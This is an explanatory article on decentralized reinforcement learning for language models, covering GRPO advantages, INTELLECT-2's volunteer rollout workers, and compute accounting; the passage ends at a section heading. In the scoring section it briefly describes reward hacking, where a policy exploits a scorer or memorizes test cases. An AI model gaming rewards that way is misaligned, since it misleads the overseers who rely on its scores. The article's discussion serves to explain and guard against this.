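# Decentralized reinforcement learning and rollout generation on untrusted machines

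## How reinforcement learning trains a reasoning model

Decentralized reinforcement learning improves a language model using computers in many places, which may belong to many owners. Most training of large models happens inside data centers, where thousands of chips exchange numbers over very fast links. Reinforcement learning depends less on fast links because much of the work is having the model write attempts at problems, and two machines can each produce an attempt without exchanging anything.

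### From predicting text to solving problems

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. Its output depends on its weights, which are billions of numbers that training adjusts. The first stage of training, called pretraining, adjusts them so that the model predicts the next token of existing text, such as web pages, books and code. The correct answer is always the token that comes next in the text, so nobody has to grade the model's predictions. The result is a base model, which continues text fluently but solves hard problems unreliably.

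Reinforcement learning starts from a model that can already attempt problems. The model writes an attempt, the attempt gets a score, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. For reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, the score is usually a verifiable reward, which a program computes, for instance by comparing the final answer with a known one or by running tests on code. Willison (2025) quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who described reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards as the new major training stage of 2025.

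*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) shows what reinforcement learning can do by itself. Researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek took a pretrained model, skipped the usual step of training it on worked examples, and applied only reinforcement learning. The resulting model, R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for high-school students. During training, its answers also grew much longer and included passages that revisited earlier steps, although the researchers had supplied no examples of such reasoning. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that this training took 100,000 hours of work by a single GPU (the chip that does most AI computing), or 3.75% of the compute used for pretraining. That is a small addition for such a large gain, though the gain depended on the pretraining already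 done. The same paper reports that reinforcement learning compute increased more than tenfold between OpenAI's models o1 and o3.

### One training step

The policy is the current version of the model being trained. A rollout is one complete attempt by the policy at a task, including its reasoning, its answer and any calls to outside tools. Rollout workers are machines that run copies of the policy to produce rollouts, and they never change the weights. The trainer is the set of machines that uses scored rollouts to update the weights.

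A step begins when prompts go out to the rollout workers. In R1-Zero's training, each step used 32 questions, and the policy wrote a group of 16 rollouts for each question, for a total of 512. Over 10,400 steps, this comes to about 5.3 million rollouts. The rollouts in a group differ because the policy draws each token at random, according to the probabilities it has computed, and one different token early on can change the rest of the attempt. DeepSeek allowed each rollout up to 32,768 tokens, and raised the limit to 65,536 late in the run.

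Next, a program scores each answer. For mathematics, DeepSeek's program gave 1 if the answer matched the reference and 0 otherwise; for programming problems, it ran the code against hidden test cases. R1-Zero also earned credit for putting its reasoning and its answer between the right tags. The need for such a program limits which tasks can be used. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because their correctness was hard to determine. It also did not use a neural network to score the reasoning tasks, because a policy under heavy training tends to find answers that the network wrongly scores highly, a failure known as reward hacking. Programs can be exploited too. The training run described in *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025), which used volunteers' machines, gave no partial credit for code that passed only some of the tests, so that memorizing the public test cases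 would earn no reward.

The trainer then computes each rollout's advantage, which is how much better or worse it scored than the average of its group. It changes the weights to make the tokens in above-average rollouts more probable and those in below-average rollouts less probable. A clipping rule limits how much any one token can contribute to an update, and a penalty keeps the policy from drifting too far from an earlier copy of itself.

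Finally, the new weights go back to the workers. The trainer often makes several updates from one set of rollouts. DeepSeek generated 8,192 rollouts at a time and split them into 16 batches of 512. Jaghouar and colleagues generated 4,096 (16 responses to each of 256 prompts) and made eight updates from them. By the last update, the rollouts come from a slightly outdated policy, so a little staleness is normal even when all the machines are in one room.

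### Group Relative Policy Optimization

Both runs compared rollouts by a method called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced and which Ge and Liang (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, call the de facto standard. The problem it addresses is that a raw score carries little information. A correct answer to an easy question is no reason to change anything, whereas a correct answer to a question the policy nearly always gets wrong is worth a good deal. The trainer therefore needs a baseline, an estimate of how well the policy would normally do on that question. The older method, Proximal Policy Optimization, obtains the baseline from a second neural network, typically about as large as the policy, which also needs training. GRPO drops the second network and uses the average score of the group:

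advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Take eight answers to one question, of which two are correct. The rewards are two ones and six zeros, with a mean of 0.25. The correct answers lie 0.75 above the mean and the wrong ones 0.25 below it. The variance is (2 × 0.75² + 6 × 0.25²) / 8 = 0.1875, and its square root, the standard deviation, is about 0.433. Each correct answer therefore has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25 / 0.433, or about −0.58. (Some software divides by seven instead of eight when it computes the variance, which gives +1.62 and −0.54. *OR Else* (2026), a paper on a variant of the method, lists this convention among the things that affect the estimate.)

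| Correct answers out of eight | Advantage of a correct answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none to score | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none to score |

The update strongly reinforces rare successes and discourages rare failures. Every token in a rollout receives the same advantage, so the update also reinforces any pointless detour in a correct answer.

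If all eight answers are correct or all eight are wrong, as in the top and bottom rows of the table, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. (The standard deviation is also zero, so software adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero.) Only the penalty for drifting can then change the weights (*Rewarding the Unlikely*, 2025), so the eight full rollouts the workers generated contribute nothing to training.

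Hard problems often produce groups in which every answer is wrong, and the model learns nothing from these. If the policy solves a problem one time in fifty, about 85% of groups of eight will contain no correct answer. If it solves the problem one time in four, about 10% will. Larger groups help, and so does selecting problems by difficulty. When Jaghouar and colleagues trained a model of 7 billion weights on an unfiltered set of mathematics problems, its rewards barely rose. They rose markedly after the team removed the problems that the starting model solved in more than half of its tries or in fewer than one in eight. Khatri and colleagues found that leaving the uninformative groups out of each batch raised the level at which performance eventually flattened out.

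Researchers disagree about whether to divide by the standard deviation. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) observes that doing so favors questions on which the answers hardly vary. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, leaves this step out. Its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) says that dividing gives small differences in behavior enormous weight in groups where every rollout is equally correct. Suppose, for example, that all eight answers are correct and one of them loses a hundredth of a point for running too long. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels out the size of the difference, so that answer gets −2.65, the same as if it were the only wrong answer among the eight.

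Ge and Liang, by contrast, prove that the division speeds up learning under mild conditions. They measured a benefit in a model with 1.5 billion weights, but found no statistically significant difference between the variants at 7 billion. Khatri and colleagues got similar performance whether they divided by the group's standard deviation, by the whole batch's, or not at all. So the subtraction seems essential and the division secondary, at least when rewards are either one or zero.

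### Why writing is slow and reading is fast

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication, and it is the unit in which people count training compute. BF16 is a format that stores each number in 16 bits, or two bytes, so a model of 32 billion weights fills about 64 GB. (The copy that Jaghouar and colleagues sent to their workers came to 62 GB.)

A model generates text one token at a time because each token depends on the ones before it. For every token, the chip reads all the weights from its memory and does a small amount of arithmetic with them. *Human-Less LLM Serving* (Lian, Chen and colleagues, 2026) works this out for a model of 7 billion weights on an Nvidia A100, a data-center GPU. At two bytes each, the weights take up 14 GB. The A100's memory delivers 2,039 GB per second, so reading the weights once takes about 7 milliseconds, which limits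 a single text to about 145 tokens per second. Each token requires roughly 2 FLOP per weight, or 14 billion FLOP, and the chip can perform 312 trillion per second. Its arithmetic units could therefore handle on the order of 10,000 tokens per second, so they are idle nearly all the time when the chip generates only one text.

A model can process a finished text much faster than it can generate one. All the tokens are already there, so the chip can fetch the weights once and apply them to thousands of tokens in parallel, and arithmetic limits the speed instead of memory. At the rates above, a rollout of 10,000 tokens takes more than a minute to generate and about a second to process. This difference often matters in decentralized training, because the workers generate rollouts while the trainer, or anyone who wants to check a rollout, mostly processes finished ones.

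Batching narrows the gap because a worker that writes 64 rollouts side by side fetches the weights once for all 64. Lian and colleagues cite measurements in which a batch of that size raised the effective use of an A100 from 5–10% to 80–90%. Some of the gap remains because each rollout also has its own KV cache (stored results for every token so far). The part of the computation that uses this cache stays limited by memory speed at any batch size, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026). This limit especially affects reasoning tasks, which pair short prompts with very long answers. DeepSeek's mathematics prompts averaged 122 tokens, while rollouts could run to tens of thousands. On such workloads, a system spends the vast majority of its time writing, according to *Understanding Inference Scaling for LLMs* (2026).

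### Dividing the work

Ordinary training systems already separate these jobs. DeepSeek's software has distinct modules for producing rollouts, scoring them and training, and Khatri and colleagues used some of their GPUs as generators and the rest as trainers. The procedure doesn't require the generators to be near the trainer. A rollout worker needs a copy of the weights and a prompt, returns text, and needs nothing from the other workers. *ECHO-2* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps training on a small central cluster and produces rollouts on scattered machines. The paper describes reinforcement learning as "agnostic to where trajectories originate", where a trajectory is a rollout.

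The formula does not account for trust. The owner of an untrusted worker, one that the trainer does not control, might save money by running a smaller model than the one requested, or might report a reward of 1 for a wrong answer. False rewards are a practical concern because Song and colleagues and Jaghouar and colleagues both have the workers score rollouts as well as write them. Updating the weights looks even harder to hand to strangers, because whoever does it decides what the model becomes. Whether writing rollouts, scoring them or updating the weights can be done on distant, untrusted machines therefore depends on how much each job requires of a machine and how much damage a dishonest owner could do.

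## What counts as decentralized: INTELLECT-2 and other cases

People call a training run decentralized when its machines are far apart, when they have different owners, or when the trainer cannot trust some of them. Writers often fail to distinguish these conditions, although each causes a different problem. Long-distance links are slow, so new weights take minutes to reach the rollout workers instead of a second or so. Machines from different owners vary in speed and leave the run when their owners want them back. Untrusted machines may return false results, so someone has to check them. A company that trains across its own data centers on two continents has only the problem of slow links.

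### Far apart but trusted

Cursor built its coding model Composer 2 by training Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model with 1.04 trillion weights, further on code and then applying reinforcement learning. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report*, the reinforcement learning job used GPUs in three regions and CPUs in four. The CPUs ran the coding environments, which are virtual machines that each hold a codebase for the policy to edit and test. Clusters in the United States and Europe generated the rollouts, and none of them needed a direct connection to the training cluster. After each step, the trainer uploaded the changes in the weights to shared cloud storage, and each rollout cluster downloaded them. The training job kept running through many partial or complete failures of the rollout and environment services.

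Control was much less spread out than the machines. Cursor ran the training and hired Fireworks AI, a company that runs models for other businesses, to produce the rollouts. Fireworks AI's *frontier rl is cheaper than you think*, a page promoting this service, quotes Cursor's Federico Cassano as counting "3 (sometimes 4) different clusters around the world". Fireworks could in principle have cheated, but Cursor, unlike a trainer that relies on anonymous volunteers, knew who its supplier was and could take its business elsewhere.

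Ruan, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *AuroraRL*, nevertheless use Composer 2 as their main example of decentralized reinforcement learning. They argue that no single region could have held the trainer, the rollout workers and all the coding environments. They call any pool of GPUs joined by ordinary network links "decentralized", which fairly describes how the machines are connected but leaves open who controls them.

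AuroraRL, built by Ruan and colleagues, has one central trainer and sends weights to GPUs that the user rents from several cloud providers. They found that 16 Nvidia H100s, split between two providers, cost $27 an hour with a minimum rental of one hour. A tightly linked cluster of the same size cost $32 or $38 an hour, with a minimum of a day or a week. With models of 4 to 14 billion weights and machines in up to four regions, AuroraRL came within about 9% of the speed of an ideal single data center.

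Ruan and colleagues set out to solve the problems of slow links, uneven hardware and machines that drop out, but not dishonest workers. That makes sense for rented machines, since a cloud provider has little to gain from faking a customer's rollouts. However, it limits what we can learn from their results about using strangers' machines. The trainer notices a crashed worker when a deadline passes, but a worker that returns plausible fake rollouts on time appears to be working normally. Song and colleagues' system, ECHO-2, has the same basic layout.

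At the other extreme, a method called SAPO has no central trainer. Each participant trains its own model and shares rollouts with the others. Participants don't have to accept weight updates from strangers, but the result is many models instead of one.

| Case | Where the machines are | Who provides the rollout workers | Does the trainer trust them? | Who updates the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
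| Composer 2 | United States and Europe | One hired company | Yes | Cursor |
| AuroraRL | Up to four regions | Several cloud providers | Yes | The user's central trainer |
| INTELLECT-2 | Wherever contributors had them | Volunteers | No | Prime Intellect |
| SAPO | Anywhere | Each participant | No | Each participant, for its own model |

### Who ran what in INTELLECT-2

INTELLECT-2 was the first large run in which strangers' computers generated the rollouts. Prime Intellect, a start-up that had already trained a 10-billion-weight model over the internet, launched it in April 2025 and released the resulting model on May 11. The run started from QwQ-32B, a 32-billion-weight reasoning model from the Chinese company Alibaba. According to the launch post by Jaghouar and colleagues, anyone could contribute, and a machine with four RTX 3090s (graphics cards sold mainly for games) was enough.

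Volunteers ran the rollout workers, and Prime Intellect ran nearly everything else. Its trusted training cluster updated the weights, and its trusted validators checked the submitted rollouts. Relay servers passed new weights from the cluster to the workers. An orchestrator program managed the pool of workers by assigning tasks and tracking which machines were online. The exception was a decentralized ledger, which recorded who owned the run and what each worker had contributed.

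To join, a volunteer installed Prime Intellect's worker software, which inspected the machine's GPU, memory, storage and internet connection and warned the owner about anything unsuitable. The software then sent the machine's details and internet address to a discovery service and registered the machine on the ledger. The orchestrator periodically checked the discovery service and sent each new machine a signed invitation, which the ledger validated. The worker then sent regular signals, called heartbeats, and received its tasks in reply. If it missed too many heartbeats, the orchestrator marked it as dead and removed it from the ledger, though it could register again later.

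New workers waited for the orchestrator to contact them so that they would not need to know its address and could not easily flood it with traffic. The team also sent weights through its own relays, because workers who passed weights to one another would have seen each other's internet addresses and could have attacked each other. These choices made the network safer for volunteers but more dependent on the company. Jaghouar and colleagues acknowledged that the orchestrator and the discovery service were potential single points of failure, and planned to replace them with a peer-to-peer design.

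The admission checks described in the paper concerned the machine, not its owner's identity, so the network was fully open. It also seems to have been fairly small, since the acknowledgments list 18 compute contributors by name or online handle. Two of the handles look like those of the paper's own authors. Some contributors had much more powerful hardware than gaming cards, including whole servers of H100s.

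Volunteers wrote and scored the rollouts for INTELLECT-2, which took about 4.5 times as much computing as the training did, but Prime Intellect made every change to the weights on its own cluster. The term "decentralized" can therefore mislead. The paper's title includes the phrase "globally decentralized reinforcement learning", and Ruan and colleagues list Prime Intellect's software, PRIME-RL, under "decentralized" architectures. Jaghouar and colleagues mention training several models independently and merging them as an idea for future work, which would spread out the training as well.

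### One round, step by step

The dataset held 285,000 tasks with verifiable rewards: 259,000 mathematics problems and 26,000 programming challenges. The team also wanted users to be able to set how long the model thinks, so each prompt included a target length in tokens, and the reward fell as the answer missed it:

total reward = task reward − 0.0003 × |target length − actual length|

An answer 1,000 tokens over or under its target therefore lost 0.3 points, compared with the 1 point given for a correct answer.

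A worker first asked a server which training step still needed rollouts. It then drew problems at random, using a seed that the validators could recompute, so that it could not choose easy ones. After writing and scoring its answers, it uploaded them with a proof of the computation. Validators checked a random selection of the uploaded files with TOPLOC, a method for detecting whether a worker has run the wrong model. Files that passed went to the trainer. The system penalized any worker whose file failed and expelled that worker from the pool.

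The trainer needed 4,096 rollouts for each round. The team timed two main runs, with target lengths of 1,000 to 4,000 tokens in one and 2,000 to 10,000 in the other.

| Stage | Shorter answers | Longer answers |
|---|---|---|
| Sending new weights to all workers | 14 minutes | 14 minutes |
| From the end of sending to a full batch of checked rollouts | 22 minutes | 29 minutes |
| Training on one batch | 22 minutes | 21 minutes |

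Sending the 62 GB of weights in 14 minutes required about 590 megabits per second, roughly the speed of a good home fiber connection. Workers with faster connections received the weights earlier and started generating answers before the others. In the run with shorter answers, the first finished file arrived about 10 minutes after the transfer ended. Checking usually took less than a minute, so it added little delay.

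The first two rows add up to 36 minutes from new weights to a full batch in one run and 43 in the other. Waiting for rollouts from the latest weights would have left the trainer idle for that long in every round, so it used rollouts generated with weights from two steps earlier. Two training steps take 42 to 44 minutes, just about long enough to cover the wait, and the team reports that the training GPUs were rarely idle. The volunteers' slow links therefore delayed training very little, though the rollouts were slightly stale.

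### A small improvement

Whether the model learned much is less clear. The rewards on the training tasks rose significantly in both runs. On standard benchmarks, the differences from QwQ-32B were small:

| Benchmark | QwQ-32B | INTELLECT-2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME24 (competition mathematics, 2024) | 76.6 | 78.8 | +2.2 |
| AIME25 (the 2025 edition) | 64.8 | 64.9 | +0.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 66.1 | 67.8 | +1.7 |
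| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 66.3 | 66.8 | +0.5 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83.4 | 81.5 | −1.9 |

The second aim, control over thinking length, failed. The model did not learn to keep its thinking to the target length within the time available, and the team tested it only at the longest setting, 10,000 tokens. The whole project ran for two weeks, so at 21 minutes a round, any one run could have had at most about 960 rounds.

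Jaghouar and colleagues attribute the small gains to the starting model, QwQ-32B, because Alibaba had already made the easy improvements through extensive reinforcement learning. They expected larger gains from a better base model, such as the newer Qwen3, or from better tasks. They attribute the drop in instruction-following to training only on mathematics and code. Prime Intellect's *INTELLECT-2 Release* (2025) also makes the point about the starting model, but still concludes that the run "demonstrates that globally distributed RL works".

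The explanation is plausible. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, which started from a model with no prior reinforcement learning, gained far more on AIME 2024. QwQ-32B was also harder to train stably than another model built on the same pretrained weights, and the team suspected that QwQ-32B's earlier reinforcement learning caused this too.

The evidence is still open to doubt. AIME24 has 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points, and a gain of 2.2 points is two-thirds of one problem. The benchmark table gives no margins of error, and the gain disappears on AIME25, a similar test with newer problems. The paper also reports no run with the same model and tasks inside a single data center, so readers can't tell whether the starting model limited the result or the stale rollouts and scattered machines did. Ruan and colleagues blame staleness, and write that PRIME-RL's way of hiding the delay from slow links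 compromises model quality. Jaghouar and colleagues found no such harm in trials on a much smaller model.

The company seems right about logistics, because volunteers' machines supplied checked rollouts fast enough for a 32-billion-parameter training run. The rising training rewards also suggest that the policy learned from those rollouts. But the sceptic seems right about capability, since the finished model was hardly better than the one anyone could already download.

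### INTELLECT-3 and the return to one cluster

Prime Intellect's next large model did show strong results, but the company trained it in one place. *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) describes a model with 106 billion weights, of which 12 billion are active for any one token. Prime Intellect started from GLM-4.5-Air-Base, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. It first trained the model on worked examples, many of them written by a DeepSeek model, and then applied reinforcement learning. Both stages ran on a single cluster of 512 Nvidia H200 GPUs over two months.

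As in INTELLECT-2, each reinforcement learning batch had 256 prompts with 16 rollouts each, and the trainer and rollout workers ran separately and asynchronously. This time, 44 servers generated rollouts and 16 trained the model, with eight GPUs per server. A step took about 25 minutes, although rollouts could now be up to 65,536 tokens long.

INTELLECT-3 scored 90.8 on AIME24 and 88.0 on AIME25, while Z.ai's own finished model from the same base scored 84.6 and 82.0. These figures compare two companies' complete training recipes, so they do not isolate what reinforcement learning added. But Senghaas and colleagues found that the scores were still rising when the run ended.

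So the company with the most experience of training on volunteers' machines did not use them for its strongest model. This is some evidence that open networks were not yet the better tool, though it does not show that they would have failed. The model's size alone would have made training over an open network harder. Its weights take up about 212 GB in BF16, and sending them at INTELLECT-2's average speed would take about 48 minutes, nearly as long as two training steps. Sending only the weights that had changed, as Cursor later did with Composer 2, would have shortened this. A cluster with 400-gigabit-per-second links avoids the problem.

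Prime Intellect did keep the asynchronous method. In its announcement, *INTELLECT-3*, the company writes that it recognized fairly early, with INTELLECT-2, that reinforcement learning would always run a few steps out of date. The reason it gives is that some rollouts on long tasks take far longer than others, and a trainer that waits for the slowest leaves most of its GPUs idle. This problem does not depend on the distance between machines. Senghaas and colleagues went further and gave workers new weights in the middle of a rollout; without this, steps took more than twice as long. So even software for a single data center has to tolerate delay, which should make it easier to move the rollout workers elsewhere later.

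Prime Intellect has since released *INTELLECT-3.1*, the same model with further reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and tool-use tasks. In July 2025 it announced SYNTHETIC-2, a collection of four million reasoning traces that contributors had generated together. The later headlines on its blog, up to June 2026, include no announcement of another training run open to outsiders. The company's business has moved toward selling training to others, and on its home page, *Own Your Intelligence*, it offers customers on-demand GPUs and dedicated clusters.

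Work on open networks has also covered pretraining, where the machines have to cooperate much more closely. *Agora* (2026) describes a system in which peers jointly pretrain one model with no leader during training. Each peer holds part of the model, so one weak machine can delay the rest. Agora therefore screens every machine before it joins. The operator can require minimum memory, bandwidth and responsiveness, and can restrict a run to particular types of chip. INTELLECT-2 could have looser requirements because its workers did not depend on one another, so a slow machine simply contributed fewer rollouts.

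## How much of the work is rollout generation

Supporters of decentralized training often argue that reinforcement learning is mostly inference, which means running a model rather than training it. Jaghouar and colleagues put the ratio of inference to training in INTELLECT-2 at about four to one, and expected the inference share to grow. Whether inference is most of the work depends on whether one compares the tokens generated with the tokens trained on, the GPU time each job takes, or the FLOP each job takes. These measures can give very different answers for the same run. If the trainer uses every rollout, the token counts are equal and training takes about three times as many FLOP as generation, yet generation may take six times as much GPU time as training.

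### Counting FLOP

A model with N active weights performs about 2N operations to generate a token, because it does one multiplication and one addition per weight. Training on that token takes about 6N. The trainer first runs the model over the token again, for another 2N, and then works backward through the model to find how each weight should change, which costs about 4N. Suppose the trainer keeps a fraction f of the generated tokens and discards the rest. Then:

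generation FLOP / training FLOP = 2N / (6N × f) = 1 / (3f)

If the trainer keeps every token, f is 1 and generation is only a quarter of the total compute. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses this count, 8N per token. Generation and training use equal compute when the trainer keeps a third of the tokens. Generation uses 4.5 times as much compute as training only when the trainer keeps about one token in 13.

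Training often takes more than 6N per token. Many GRPO runs pass each rollout through a frozen earlier copy of the model to compute the penalty for drifting from it. This adds 2N, so *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts 10N per token in total, including generation. A trainer that makes several updates from one set of rollouts also needs each token's probability before the first update. Computing this in a separate pass brings the total to 12N, according to *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026). With both additions, the ratio of generation to training compute drops to 1/(5f), and generation is a sixth of the total when the trainer keeps every rollout.

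### The 4.5-fold ratio in INTELLECT-2

INTELLECT-2's trainer seems to have needed both additions. The team penalized drift, and it recomputed the token probabilities on its own cluster because those from the workers' software were numerically unstable. By this count, a ratio of 4.5 means the trainer kept about one token in 22.

The trainer discarded some rollouts through online filtering, which drops a group if all its rollouts earn the same reward. The workers kept generating until the trainer had a full batch of useful groups. Jaghouar and colleagues do not report how many groups they dropped, but it seems very unlikely that the filter removed more than nine in ten. The total reward depended on length, so two correct answers of different lengths would usually earn slightly different rewards. A filter on the total reward would have removed almost nothing for this reason, though one on correctness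 alone could have removed more.

The paper does not explain how the team counted FLOP. It calls the figure the ratio "of training to inference", though the same sentence makes clear that inference took more. The team may have multiplied the running time of each group of GPUs by the group's peak speed. This would measure the computing capacity assigned to each job, including unused capacity, and 4.5 would then be an ordinary result. The figure is reasonable evidence that volunteers supplied most of the hardware, but weak evidence that their machines did most of the arithmetic.

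In *Divergent Paths*, Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026) used GRPO to train an 8-billion-parameter model to handle retail customers' requests with software tools. The model processed 2.49 billion tokens during rollouts and was trained on 0.108 billion, or one in 23. By the formula, generation took nearly eight times as many FLOP as training, or 89% of the total.

Discarded groups explain only part of this. Each batch had 20 groups, of which 8 to 20 survived the filter, so filtering accounts for at most a factor of 2.5. Most of the rest probably comes from reprocessing earlier conversation, which the model does at each of an agent's many turns and which the count includes. A worker that kept its KV cache between turns could avoid much of this reprocessing, which would lower the true ratio.

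### Measured shares of GPU time

Measurements of GPU time support the "mostly inference" claim much better. Qin, He and colleagues (2025), in *Seer*, timed three workloads at Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that develops the Kimi models. *EfficientRollout* (2026) gives timings for a smaller model. Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, surveyed the field and took their own measurements using prompts from a commercial service.

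| Source | Workload | Rollout share of step time |
|---|---|---|
| Qin and colleagues | Kimi K2 | 87% |
| Qin and colleagues | Moonlight | 84% |
| Qin and colleagues | Qwen2-VL-72B | 63% |
| *EfficientRollout* | Qwen2.5-7B, first 20 steps | 64% on average |
| Gholipour and colleagues | Long reasoning | 58% |
| Gholipour and colleagues | Shorter answers | 49% |

Rollout generation's share of the work depends on the length of the outputs. Gholipour and colleagues cite earlier measurements of about 70%, 85% and, for long outputs, over 90%.

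For Kimi K2, generation took 87% of the time, training took 10%, and sending out the new weights took 3%. If the trainer used every rollout, generation took a third as much arithmetic as training but almost nine times as long, so the chips would have done arithmetic about 26 times more slowly while generating than while training.

Some systems use separate GPUs for generation and training, and their owners also assign most of the GPUs to generation, as Prime Intellect did for INTELLECT-3. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models, lists 20 servers for generation and 8 for training for a model of 32 billion weights, and 7 and 2 for one of 7 billion. Even so, the larger model's training GPUs spent 75% of their time waiting for rollouts. Counting only the time when the training GPUs were busy, the report puts generation at about 5 times training for the larger model and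 14 times for the smaller. (Dividing 7/2 by a quarter gives 14, but dividing 20/8 by a quarter gives 10, not 5, and the report does not explain the difference.) Generation also used most of the energy in these models' reinforcement learning, according to *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026).

### Why rollouts take so long

Part of the reason is that memory speed limits generation, as described earlier. *Think Before You Grid-Search* (2026) describes an Nvidia H20 generating 64 texts at once. With the memory running at 80% of its top speed, the arithmetic units reach only 12% of theirs. An A100 has more arithmetic capacity relative to its memory speed, so the same workload would use only about 6% of that capacity. Both figures are far below the 80–90% that Lian and colleagues cite for batches of the same size, so the benefit of batching must vary a good deal with the model and the texts.

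A few very long rollouts also hold up the rest. *EfficientRollout* describes one Qwen2.5-7B step in which half of the rollouts finished within 13 seconds and 99% within 30, but the last one took 88, so only the final 1% were still running for about two-thirds of the time. Qin and colleagues saw answers range from a few hundred tokens to 96,000, and the long tail accounted for nearly half of the rollout time in one workload.

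As rollouts finish, some GPUs run out of work. Others still have one or two long rollouts and lose the benefit of batching. *TIDE* (2026) estimates that idle and inefficient GPUs together wasted 17–40% of the GPU hours in each step on mathematics and database tasks.

A scheduler can reduce this waste if it can predict which rollouts will be long. Qin and colleagues found that answers to the same prompt tend to have similar lengths, so their system uses one early answer to estimate the length of the others and starts the groups it expects to be long first. This method has limits, since *DARTS* (2026) reports that the longest answer to a prompt can be over ten times the average length for that prompt. The trainer can also start its next update without waiting for the slowest rollouts, as INTELLECT-3's did, but some rollouts will then be stale when it uses them.

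Agents add another delay because they wait for tools. A coding agent may search a codebase, edit files and run tests within one rollout (NVIDIA, 2026), and its GPU can be idle while it waits. In *RollArt* (2025), waiting for the environments (the simulated computers or games in which the agents act) made rollouts up to 21.3% longer. When environments failed, the average time rose to 513 seconds, and resetting them took 78% of the rollout time. In *PEARL* (2026), rollouts took 81.8% of the running time for an agent trained to fix software bugs, even with four times as many GPUs as training had.

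A GPU uses GPU time but does no arithmetic while it waits for a tool or for another GPU to finish its last rollout. Generation can therefore take up most of a run's GPU time while training does most of the arithmetic.

### How filtering and hard tasks change the share

Online filtering raises generation's share of the FLOP because workers generate rollouts that the trainer never uses. The effect is small until the tasks become very hard. The table below assumes groups of 16 rollouts (as in INTELLECT-2), a reward of one or zero, and right and wrong answers of equal length. It uses the basic figure of 6N FLOP for training on each token.

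| Chance that one attempt succeeds | Groups with both right and wrong answers | Generation FLOP / training FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 4 | 99% | 0.34 |
| 1 in 10 | 81% | 0.41 |
| 1 in 50 | 28% | 1.2 |
| 1 in 100 | 15% | 2.2 |
| 1 in 200 | 8% | 4.3 |

The figures are the same for very easy tasks, with the first column as the chance of failure. So filtering alone would produce a ratio of 4.5 only if the policy solved, or failed, its typical problem about once in 200 attempts.

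The trainer can either replace the groups it drops or do without them. INTELLECT-2's workers replaced them, so each step required more rollouts. Khatri and colleagues trained on a smaller batch instead. The ratio of rollout generation to training is the same in both cases, but replacement gives the workers more to do in each step. Jaghouar and colleagues welcomed this because it let them use more volunteers.

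The ratio of generation compute to training compute is expected to rise further as models take on harder tasks, where successes are rare and most of the compute goes into searching for them. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) calculates the compute needed in the extreme case where the trainer uses only correct answers. For a model with N parameters, if finding a correct answer takes R attempts of D tokens each, generation takes 2RND FLOPs and training on that answer takes 6ND. Generation therefore takes more compute than training once R exceeds three.

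But a developer who pays for wasted rollouts has good reason to avoid them. Khatri and colleagues permanently dropped any problem that the policy had solved in at least 90% of its attempts, and Senghaas and colleagues dropped those it always solved. Other methods predict which problems will be uninformative before the workers attempt them. Two that Gholipour and colleagues list are GRESO, which needed 3.35 times fewer rollouts, and MoPPS, which needed 75–79% fewer.

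Gill and colleagues stopped rollouts once a small model could predict whether they would succeed. This reduced the run's total FLOP by up to 47.3% with little change in the success rate. Methods like this lower the rollout share, whereas filtering after generation raises it. Harder tasks therefore need not make inference a growing share of reinforcement learning compute.

### Which measure to use

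GPU time is the better guide to how much work a developer can move to other machines, because it reflects the hardware that rollouts occupy. To decide how many workers a run needs, Song and colleagues use a still more practical measure, the number of finished rollouts per minute. Their rule requires the workers to finish a batch in the time left over after new weights arrive:

rollouts needed per minute = rollouts per batch / (minutes to train on a batch − minutes to send weights)

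Suppose a batch has 4,000 rollouts, training on it takes 20 minutes and sending the weights takes 10. The workers then have 10 minutes to generate the next batch, so they must finish 400 rollouts per minute to keep the trainer busy. If the trainer sends weights only after every second batch, they have 30 minutes to produce 8,000 rollouts, or about 267 per minute. These required rates don't depend on the FLOP in each rollout. The contribution of a gaming card or a data-center server is the number of rollouts it delivers per minute, including time spent waiting for memory, tools or the network.

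Legal thresholds are usually set in FLOP, so idle time does not count toward them. Rollouts can account for anywhere from a sixth to nearly nine-tenths of the FLOP, so a developer's total depends heavily on whether it includes them. Standard software does not always record them. *Planner-R1* (2025) notes that the training framework VERL reports FLOP only for the weight updates. A developer who relied on that number would miss at least a quarter of the FLOP in a simple run that used every rollout, and 89% in the run by Gill and colleagues.

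## What must be sent between machines, compared with pretraining

Generating rollouts takes up much of a run's hardware, but sending them to the trainer takes very little bandwidth because they are text, which is tiny compared with a model's weights. Most of the traffic goes the other way, because the trainer has to keep sending the rollout workers new copies of the policy. Over ordinary internet connections, sending a full copy can take longer than generating the rollouts. However, about 99% of the weights usually look the same after a training step, so the trainer can leave those out and send roughly a hundredth as much.

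### What pretraining machines exchange

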